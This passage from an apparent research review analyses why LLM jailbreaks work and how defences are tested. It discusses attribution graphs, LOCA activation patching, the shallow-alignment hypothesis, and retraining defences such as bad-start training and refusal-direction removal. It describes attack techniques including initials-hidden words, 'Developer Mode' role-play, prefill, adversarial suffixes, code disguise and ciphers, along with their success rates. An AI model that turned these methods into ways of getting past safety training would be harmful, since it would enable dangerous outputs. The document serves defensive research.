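Attribution graphs also show only active features, whereas a jailbreak often has to be explained by a refusal feature that stayed off. Lindsey and colleagues found weakly active refusal features by comparing the jailbreak with the plain request, but they acknowledge that the graph doesn't show why the model didn't start to refuse.

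The replacement model can also reach the same output as the original through different computations. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the underlying model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so links between nearby layers are more trustworthy than long chains of links.

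The researchers labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of changing them, which guards against fitting the labels to the results. However, they typically tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a hypothesis.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The jailbreaks that are easiest to trace may not be typical. Outsiders can't check this case directly because Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

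### A similar prompt with a different explanation

Small changes to the prompt altered the outcome. When the researchers replaced one disguising word with another that began with the same letter, the model usually refused soon after it started giving instructions. The pressure to finish the sentence was evidently not always strong enough to prevent a refusal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another variant, with the letters of "bomb" separated by spaces. The researchers expected it to fall between the plain request and the jailbreak. Haiku refused, but the graph contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. They reasoned that Haiku should therefore give the same refusal when asked how to *detect* a bomb, and it did.

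| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refuses | Answers |
| With spaced letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in initials | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers |

Combining "bomb" with "make" may trigger refusal of the plain request, but the middle row shows that this combination isn't necessary for every refusal that involves a bomb. The researchers couldn't find what triggered the refusal in that row, because their tracing led mostly to error nodes. They speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training.

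The graph did lead to a surprising prediction that anyone with access to the model could have checked with an ordinary prompt. A correct prediction about a new prompt is better evidence for a graph than another intervention on the prompt it was built from.

### The wrong comparison

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. In those four cases, they removed the three most important features that had appeared only under attack, but this never restored the refusal. They conclude that the vulnerability is spread across many pathways, although their abstract says that targeted interventions improved robustness.

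Four cases are too few to establish much. If removing the features restored a refusal half the time, there would be about a 6% chance of four failures in a row. The more serious problem is that the researchers compared each attack with a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe. Features that appear only in the attack may simply represent its dangerous topic, in which case we wouldn't expect removing them to restore a refusal. To explain why the attack worked, the researchers would have needed to compare it with a version that the model refused.

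### Searching for the fewest changes

LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method, makes that comparison and looks for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that brings the refusal back. The possible changes are patches along the directions of a sparse autoencoder. At a chosen layer, LOCA does the following:

1. It matches each token of the jailbreak to one in the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens because the two differ in length.
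2. For every token and every direction, it estimates how much a patch would bring the probabilities for the first word of the reply closer to those for the plain request.
3. It makes the patch with the best estimate.
4. It recalculates all the estimates with that patch in place and repeats the process, up to 20 times.

The gap between the two sets of probabilities is their KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For a direction **v**, the estimated change in the gap is

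(**g·v**) × ((**h**plain − **h**jailbreak)**·v**),

where **g** is the gradient, or how steeply the gap changes as the jailbreak's activation changes. If the gap falls by 0.5 for each unit along **v**, and the two activations differ by 1.2 units, the estimate is a fall of 0.6. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes that the slope stays constant. Across 200 jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes and were least accurate in the earliest layer.

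On that model, LOCA needed an average of six to eight patches in early layers to restore the refusing first word. It needed about nine on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B, though in some of these models it only worked from later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 patches. Those methods average their estimates over all the tokens and choose every patch at once, and LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it the same limitations. The comparison shows that LOCA is a better search method, but the changes it finds aren't necessarily the ones the attack made.

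### One prompt at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a prompt that told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to obtain illegal firearms. They ran the search separately at layers 11 and 3.

| Layer | Where LOCA made the change | What the direction seems to respond to | Change | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Template word that introduces the reply | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
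| 11 | Punctuation in the prompt | Requests for computer code | −1.48 | 0.04 (refuses) |
| 3 | Part of the word "fabricating" | Generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Template word that introduces the reply | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | Text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | A full stop in the prompt | Text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
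| 3 | Marker that ends the user's turn | Harmless questions in a chat | +0.70 | 0.40 (refuses) |

The layer 11 result is easy to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the jailbreak suppressed a concept linked to harmful requests and made operating in Developer Mode seem like answering a harmless question about code.

The layer 3 result is much harder to interpret. The first change affected a direction with no clear pattern, at a point where the prompt tells the model to make up answers it doesn't know. Kumar and Ahuja take this as evidence that the model treated making up website addresses as harmless. The last change strengthened a direction that responds to harmless questions, yet it produced the refusal. They say they have probably misinterpreted that direction.

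They may well be right, but the same doubt applies to the other labels. If researchers accept labels that fit their explanation and reject those that don't, the labels provide little evidence for it. Only the first row of the third column mentions harm or refusal, so the interpretation relies heavily on where the changes fell in the prompt.

The two results could describe successive stages of one process, since layer 11 computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Someone could test this by making the five changes at layer 3 and measuring the activations along the two directions at layer 11. If the results do describe one process, the activation should rise along the direction for harmful requests and fall along the one for code.

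### More than one smallest set

More than one small set of changes may restore refusal. Suppose each of four changes raises a refusal score by 1, and the model refuses at a score of 2. Any two changes are then enough, so there are six smallest sets, some of which share no changes.

LOCA might not find a smallest set, because it picks the best change at each step without looking ahead. Suppose change A raises the score by 4, while changes B and C raise it by 3 each alone but by 10 together. If the model refuses at a score of 8, the search picks A first and then has to add both B and C, even though B and C would have been enough without A. Dropping each change in turn from the final set would show that A was unnecessary.

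*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates the uniqueness problem in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. One network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The researchers found several parts of the network that could each compute this function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same part. Two incompatible algorithms both passed a strict causal test.

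*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Mahale varied seven choices that researchers have to make when they look for the connections behind a behaviour, using only published settings, and turned each result into a standard statement. Across the 7,561 results, 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. When the statement named only the region of the model responsible, and only results of the same size were compared, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random sets of connections disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the method does better than chance, but not by enough for one run to establish where the behaviour comes from.

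Mahale studied a behaviour rather than a single prompt, using one task in one small model, so these percentages don't apply directly to LOCA. But researchers could apply the same remedy by rerunning LOCA without the directions in its first explanation, or with another autoencoder, and reporting what recurs. If LOCA finds a second set just as small, the first explanation is one of several.

To stop one jailbreak, it is enough to find any set of directions that works. Explaining why the jailbreak succeeded requires more evidence, because the attack may have changed the directions in one set without changing the role of another.

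### What a large search can find

In the case study, LOCA had more than 125,000 candidate directions at each of several hundred tokens, or tens of millions of possible first changes. A search that large for changes that produce refusal may well find some that work for reasons unrelated to the attack.

One of Kumar and Ahuja's own checks makes this worry more serious. When they matched the tokens within the two requests at random, LOCA worked about as well. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar information about safety. Alternatively, the search may be flexible enough to succeed by copying almost any activations.

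Copying from a harmless request, while still searching for changes that produce a refusal, would help distinguish these possibilities. If six changes are still enough, the refusal doesn't depend on anything specific to the refused request. Kwon found this kind of result when an average state from harmless prompts restored refusal as well as one from harmful prompts did. Making the same changes to harmless requests and the reverse changes to the plain request, two controls from steering experiments, would also help.

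### The first word and the rest

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the most probable first word matches that of the original refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the first word of Haiku's plain refusal. But in their jailbreak the model began by complying and then refused, which shows that a response can change substantially after its first word.

Conversely, a reply can open with a refusal and then comply, as in one Kumar and Ahuja describe that gave a second answer in "Developer Mode". The replies to the plain request and the jailbreak began with the same word in 10.0% of eligible pairs on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2. The gap in those pairs is already small, so LOCA has almost nothing to correct.

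Kumar and Ahuja graded complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods. But they generated those replies after applying all 20 patches, and the minimal explanations typically contain far fewer. A direct check of these explanations would stop patching once the first word changes, generate the whole reply, and grade it for refusal, harmful content and coherence.

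### Labels are hypotheses too

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label depends on the texts they search. Anthropic found that some features in its graphs looked specific to making bombs only because the public examples were too narrow. One of them activated more strongly on a username containing the letters "bomb" than on a question about how to make a bomb.

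Researchers can mislabel features even in arithmetic, where they can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect more difficulty with "dozens of gradations of refusal features."

The autoencoder's training data also matters. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's directions much easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, and suggest that this is because Llama's autoencoder was trained partly on chats. A better label would come from someone who hasn't seen what the patch does, and would predict how strongly the direction activates on new texts, including texts that almost fit the label. For the direction that seemed to represent harmless questions, this test might reveal what else those questions had in common.

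### From one prompt to a class

A single well-tested case can disprove a universal claim. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about Haiku, a model doesn't always represent a request as harmful before it starts to answer. The case can't establish how many jailbreaks work that way. Suppose researchers sampled *n* successful prompts at random and found the same mechanism in all of them. They could then be 95% confident that the mechanism's share of the class is at least

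0.05^(1/*n*).

If an explanation holds for every prompt in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of prompts it holds for is only 5% with one prompt and 74% with ten. Even these figures would be too high for prompts chosen because they were easy to trace.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied a class directly. They wrote four role-play templates, divided each into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of those parts. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For each span of tokens, they compared the average difference between harmful and harmless activations inside the role-play, **d**, with the same difference for plain requests, **r**:

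score = **d·r** / **r·r**.

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along **r** as it was without the role-play, and 0 means none of it remains along **r**. Across three model families, when a role-play succeeded, the score stayed high over the request but fell at the template tokens just before the reply. The drop was larger when the model answered than when it refused despite the role-play. Reversing selected changes at the template tokens restored refusals.

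The researchers chose their interventions using one set of requests, tested them on others, and compared the selected attention heads with random groups. Case reports usually lack these controls. The researchers also found that a part of the role-play with little effect by itself could have a large effect when combined with other parts. Deleting one sentence from one successful prompt may therefore give a misleading idea of what that sentence does in other prompts.

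An average score of 0.5 doesn't show whether every prompt lost half of the difference, or half the prompts lost all of it and the rest lost none. Running LOCA on individual prompts from the same templates could help distinguish these cases, provided the directions it finds also restore refusal on prompts it hasn't searched.

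## Retraining the model to test an explanation

Patching and steering act on a trained model, so testing claims about training requires experiments that change the training. Most such experiments are attempts to build a defence. Researchers start from an explanation of why jailbreaks work, train a model to remove the supposed weakness, and measure how often attacks still succeed.

### A few words deep

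Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A chat model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. We can write the probability of a harmful reply as

P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

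Training can bring the product to zero by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor is still close to 1, an attacker who gets the model past the first token will get the whole reply.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training might affect only the early tokens. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by helping. When developers instead reward a model for its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise it for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the base model, standard training methods mainly change the early tokens. The intuition is that training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, and given "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well.

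Comparisons with base models support the hypothesis. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model therefore learns most of what follows a refusal's opening during pretraining. This means safety training could take a shortcut by teaching only the opening, but the comparison doesn't show that it does so.

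To check that, they gave the chat and base versions of Llama and Gemma models the same prewritten harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The gap, measured as KL divergence, was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Part of this decline may be unrelated to safety, because earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found a similar pattern in other contexts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with the hypothesis in selected models.

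### Training on bad starts

If the hypothesis is right, a model that learns to refuse after starting a harmful answer should resist attacks that depend on such a start. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless requests, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

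After this training, the model differed more from the base model at later positions, as the researchers intended. Its win rate on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives attack success rates. The sampling attack tries many settings for how randomly the model picks its words and keeps the most harmful reply.

| Attack (request set) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
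| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Half of the new safety examples were ordinary refusals, so extra refusal training could explain some of the improvement. Qi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same requests without the bad starts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with four models in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for the original model, after refusal training, and after refusal training with bad starts, in that order.

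| Model | Prefill attack | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.8%, 82.7%, 3.0% | 24%, 62%, 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.1%, 64.5%, 0.2% | 34%, 42%, 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8%, 91.0%, 0.6% | 82%, 78%, 40% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5%, 10.0%, 0.2% | 46%, 40%, 2% |

This is strong evidence that the bad starts, not the extra refusals, protected the models against prefill attacks. The bad starts also helped against suffix attacks, but less reliably, and Llama 3 became more vulnerable to suffixes than it was originally. Adding bad starts made no consistent difference against requests disguised as computer code. The hypothesis therefore explains prefill attacks well, suffix attacks partly, and the code attack hardly at all.

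Models trained to recover from a harmful opening can still fail when the opening is longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to recover in this way. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the request set, while the original model almost never refused. They conclude that the training only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a similar decline in refusals with a different training method, which substantially increased the depth at which Llama could still refuse but did little for Qwen3.

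Zhang and colleagues also restored refusals without retraining, by inserting the template marker that introduces the assistant's reply into the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused over 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than 25% after only 100 tokens without the marker. This result is consistent with the shallow-training hypothesis, because the marker makes the next word the first word of a new reply. But it suggests that refusal depends on whether the model is at the start of a turn, not on how many tokens it has written.

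### Refusing without the refusal direction

Xie and colleagues built a defence on the explanation that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. While training a model to refuse, they randomly removed the direction from its activations so that it had to learn to refuse without it. At their preferred setting, each layer had a 50% chance of being selected, and each token in a selected layer had a 50% chance of losing the direction, so any given activation lost it about a quarter of the time. They combined this with bad starts of 20 to 25 tokens.

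If the explanation is right, the model should keep refusing when someone removes the direction, and it should resist jailbreaks that work by suppressing that direction. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers tested each ingredient with and without the other, so the results help separate their effects.

| Training | Prefill | Refusal direction removed | Adversarial suffix | Request disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
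| Refusals only | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62% | 58.8% |
| With bad starts | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50% | 46.7% |
| With random removal | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50% | 5.2% |
| With both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |

Each ingredient protected the model against the attack it targeted but did little against the other attack. A model that could refuse without its refusal direction still answered 83.7% of requests under a prefill attack, so suppressing that direction can't fully explain why prefill attacks work on this model. Either ingredient alone barely weakened suffix attacks, but the two together almost stopped them. Perhaps a suffix can exploit either weakness, so fixing only one leaves the other available.

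Random removal accounted for most of the drop in the success rate of the code attack, which was not in the training data. This seems to support the idea that the code attack suppresses the refusal direction, but another experiment by Xie and colleagues casts doubt on it. In that experiment, they removed a different direction at each layer during training instead of the same one throughout. The code attack's success rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, even though the resulting model still depended on its refusal direction to refuse. Removing that direction gave a 77.4% success rate, about the same as with bad starts alone.

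The full method also worked less well on some other models. On Mistral 7B, the code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% before any retraining. On Llama 2 7B, removing a refusal direction computed from the retrained model still succeeded 36.9% of the time. Llama 3 refused 29.0% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests after the full training, compared with 20.0% after training with bad starts alone, so some of its extra resistance may come from refusing more in general.

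### Training harm and refusal together

*HARC* builds on Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. It measured both signals during successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Persona attacks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Requests rewritten by a second model lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and requests disguised as code lowered both. The rewritten requests are hard for the theory to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active.

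The defence trains both signals to be high whenever a request is harmful. It measures each as a cosine similarity and applies the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − harm) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal).

If the harm signal is 0.4 and the refusal signal is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. For harmless requests, the training penalises any positive reading. A matching penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the researchers found that the harm signal often returns during an attack. The formula adds two separate penalties and does not require one signal to cause the other, although the researchers describe the method as coupling the two signals.

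If this explanation is correct, the training should stop attacks that lower only one signal and do little against those that lower both. The right comparison is a model with the same refusal training and the same term to preserve its harmless answers, but without the coupling penalties. The table gives average harmfulness scores from a language-model judge, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each cell lists the scores for the original model, the comparison model and the model trained with the full method, in that order.

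| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 0.47, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.75, 0.35, 0.14 |
| Persuasion | 0.66, 0.13, 0.01 | 0.73, 0.36, 0.04 |
| Request disguised as code | 0.35, 0.39, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.34 |

Without the comparison model, we would overestimate the effect of the coupling. On Llama, ordinary refusal training accounts for about 70% of the total improvement against rewritten requests and 80% against persuasion. The coupling penalties improved resistance further without making the model refuse indiscriminately. On one test, the full method refused 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 6.5% for the comparison model.

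Whether the code attack behaved as predicted depends on how we measure the change. Relative to the comparison model, the coupling penalties on Llama cut the score by two thirds for rewriting and over 90% for persuasion, but by only a quarter for code. In absolute terms, the three reductions were almost the same, at 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10. After training, the code attack's harm and refusal readings still resembled those of harmless requests, so a rise in those signals probably doesn't explain why its score fell. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to defeat the new training, which would have been a harder test of the explanation.

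### When a defence works, and when it fails

How much should a successful defence increase our confidence in the explanation behind it? That depends on how likely the defence was to work anyway:

new odds = old odds × P(works | explanation right) / P(works | explanation wrong).

Suppose a defence has a 90% chance of working if the explanation is right. If extra safety training weakens most attacks, the defence might have a 60% chance of working even if the explanation is wrong. Success would then multiply the odds that the explanation is right by only 1.5. If a matched comparison rules out the effect of extra training, the 60% might drop to 10%, and success would multiply the odds by 9.

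Even with a good comparison, a defence can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Training could give a model a new safeguard that blocks an attack without repairing the weakness the attack exploits, which seems to have happened in Xie and colleagues' experiment with a different direction at each layer. They could have tested the role of the refusal direction more directly by randomly removing an unrelated direction of similar strength during training. The equivalent control for *HARC* would be to apply the same penalties along two unrelated directions.

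A defence can also fail even though the explanation is right, because the training didn't make the intended change. *HARC* attributes its weaker results on the code attack to this. Its method strengthens existing signals, and the code attack leaves almost no signal to strengthen.

Xie and colleagues' results with the 50% chances reduced to 30% show another way this can happen. Removing the original model's refusal direction from the retrained model gave only an 11.1% success rate, but removing the retrained model's own refusal direction gave 73.5%. Retraining had apparently given the model a new refusal direction instead of teaching it to refuse without one. This failure therefore provides little evidence about how jailbreaks worked on the original model. A failed defence counts against an explanation only if researchers have checked that the training made the intended change.

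### Changing the weight of each objective

None of these defences directly tests the competing-objectives hypothesis of Wei and colleagues. Kwon's experiments on base models support the idea that the pull to continue an agreeable opening comes from pretraining, but they don't vary how strongly training rewards safety. A direct test would start from one base model, keep the data and the amount of training fixed, and change only the weight *w* in

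objective = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × helpfulness.

Researchers could then give every resulting model matched prompts, such as an agreeing opening and an equally long neutral one. If the hypothesis is right, the agreeing opening should lose its advantage as *w* rises, and an attack that relies on an unfamiliar cipher should be affected less. They would also have to test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would show no difference between the openings either.

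The closest existing experiments vary the mix of training data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. Safety improved less as more general data was added. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) varied the balance between general and safety data, and every mixture with general data protected against attacks less well than safety data alone. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) isolated the share of general data more carefully, testing six shares from 10% to 60%, but it ran each only once and used as few as 16 test prompts.

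The competing-objectives explanation predicts these results, but dilution could also produce them. A model may learn any behaviour less well when a smaller share of its training examples teaches it, even if nothing else in the training opposes it.

Other experiments change the training objective. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) separately varied the model that scores harm and the rule that penalises it, and found that each change helped on a jailbreak benchmark. This tests how training enforces safety, not how much it weighs safety against helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared models trained to score replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. These reward models provide the scores used in training. The combined model often did worse than the specialised ones, which suggests that the objectives interfere. But the harmlessness model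 beat the helpfulness model on adversarial tests of helpfulness, so the two objectives don't always conflict.

Any such experiment also needs repeated runs. Chang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which jailbreak prompts worked. When two models shared a base model and differed only in the random seed for later training, the correlation was 0.984. It fell to 0.811 with a different pretraining seed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well. Someone who pretrained one model under each of two objectives could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the objective. Starting from a shared base model avoids most of this problem, but the seed for later training still accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often models answered jailbreak prompts.

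### Did scale remove jailbreaks?

In 2023, Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would not solve the problem. They thought larger models would still have conflicting objectives, and that every new ability could give attackers a method that safety training didn't cover. For example, they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 couldn't use reliably.

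The evidence from 2026 fits the prediction that scale alone would not remove jailbreaks. Cisco found no major chatbot fully resistant to attack, and cipher attacks that produced gibberish on GPT-4 work on newer models that can use the cipher. Since 2023, developers have also changed their training data, their safety training and the filters around their models, and attackers have improved. If jailbreaks have survived all these changes, scale alone probably wouldn't have removed them, unless some of the other changes made models more vulnerable. But the evidence only weakly supports the reasons behind the prediction, because almost any explanation of jailbreaks predicts that some will still work.

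Comparing models of different sizes from the same family removes some of these differences. *HARC* reports harmfulness scores for two such pairs before any retraining. The average score over four attacks rose from 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.62 on the 70B version, but fell from 0.63 on Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.52 on the 72B version. Only the code attack was more effective on the larger model in both families, with its score roughly doubling on Llama and rising by half on Qwen. The code attack's increase fits the idea that larger models are better at understanding disguised requests.

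The models in each pair may differ in more than size, however, because developers can train models in the same family differently. The judge also gives higher scores to replies that fulfil the harmful request more completely, so a larger model could score higher because its answers are better, even if it refuses just as often. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same safety training, repeat each run with different seeds, and count refusals separately from poor answers.

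## Proposed standards for causal claims about model internals

In most experiments on refusal, researchers alter something inside a model or in its training, and the model then refuses more or less often. Whether this change supports their explanation depends on what else could have caused it. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers on model internals rarely address this question.

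They sum up their argument as "validation is not identification." An experiment validates an explanation if an intervention has the effect that the explanation predicts. It identifies the mechanism only if, under stated assumptions, no rival mechanism would have had that effect. Kwon's patching experiment validated the harm explanation but did not identify the mechanism. Inserting an average state from harmful prompts restored refusal almost every time, as the explanation predicted, but so did inserting one from harmless prompts.

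Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics. An economist who compares the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course has to assume something about what those who took it would have earned without it. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but they state them in their papers, so readers know what to dispute.

### Five disclosures

Under the proposal, the authors of a paper would:

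1. state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause, if they claim one;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with what each one asserts, why they find it plausible and what evidence supports it;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
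5. discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu also list assumptions that common methods rely on.

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patched parts account for every causal pathway. The patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. The outcome measure captures the behaviour of interest. |
| Probing followed by ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small set of directions. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept and nothing else. |
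| Sparse autoencoders | The directions are the model's own and not an arbitrary redescription. They can't be split further. Each stands for one concept. Together they include everything that matters causally. |

The assumptions about sparse autoencoders look the weakest. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the directions in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so it is hard to argue that either had recovered the model's own set of concepts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

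Some claims need only some of the assumptions in the table. Patching can show that an attention head contributes to refusal even if other heads contribute too. The assumption about every causal pathway matters only when someone claims that the patched heads are the whole mechanism.

### What the audits found

Lin and Liu checked ten papers on model internals against their standard. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The two papers that distinguished validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so we can't infer from these counts how common the practice is.

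Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a validation score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. A section on assumptions would be in the body of a paper, so their finding none adds little to the earlier count of zero.

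The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think this strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. The disagreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

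Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined how papers word their claims. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as their running example:

- Association: do certain activations go along with refusal? A probe can answer this, but it can't show that the model computes refusal there.
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Steering can answer this for the conditions tested, but can't show that this is the only mechanism or that it will hold for new jailbreaks.
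- Counterfactual: for this particular jailbroken prompt, what change would have made the model refuse?

Some researchers describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without extra supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the question is only whether changing an activation would change the model's response to one prompt, because researchers can make the change and rerun the prompt. It is much harder to show what the activation represented, or that the result holds for other prompts.

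Joshi and colleagues scored claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method had reached. Language models did the coding, with some human checks, and the result depended heavily on the model, ranging from 34% to 66% when seven models coded the same claims independently. The definitions are also unsettled, since the coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim while their checklist for other researchers treats it as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy.

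### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a useful account of what makes an experiment demanding. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. Careful wording and a list of assumptions don't make an experiment more demanding. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) traces the idea of severe testing to Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by exposing accepted views to tests that could detect departures from them.

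By this standard, Kwon's patching experiment barely tested the harm explanation, because it would have given the same result even if harm had played no part.

*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that, for Mayo, severity depends on the whole procedure and how often it would mislead if repeated. How researchers found a result therefore matters as well as the result itself. In another of Kwon's experiments, the best of 24 random directions restored more refusals than the harm direction did. A researcher who tried all 24 and reported only the best would have shown a larger effect than the harm direction's without providing any evidence about harm.

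### Removing only the variable

A severe test needs a control that would expose the specific mistake a researcher is worried about. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for building one. The researcher names the variable that is supposed to matter, then repeats the intervention in a form that preserves everything else as far as possible but carries no information about that variable. Only the excess counts as evidence:

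specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control.

Eftekharizadeh developed the standard to study self-explanation, not jailbreaks. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation used the expert's opinion anyway.

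In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Erasing them changed how the model began its explanation only slightly, but clearly more than erasing a random direction did. Many papers would have counted this as a positive result without the further control that Eftekharizadeh ran, which was to fit directions by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the expert's choice. Erasing these directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule, fixed in advance, required the upper confidence limit on that share to be below 50%, so the claim failed.

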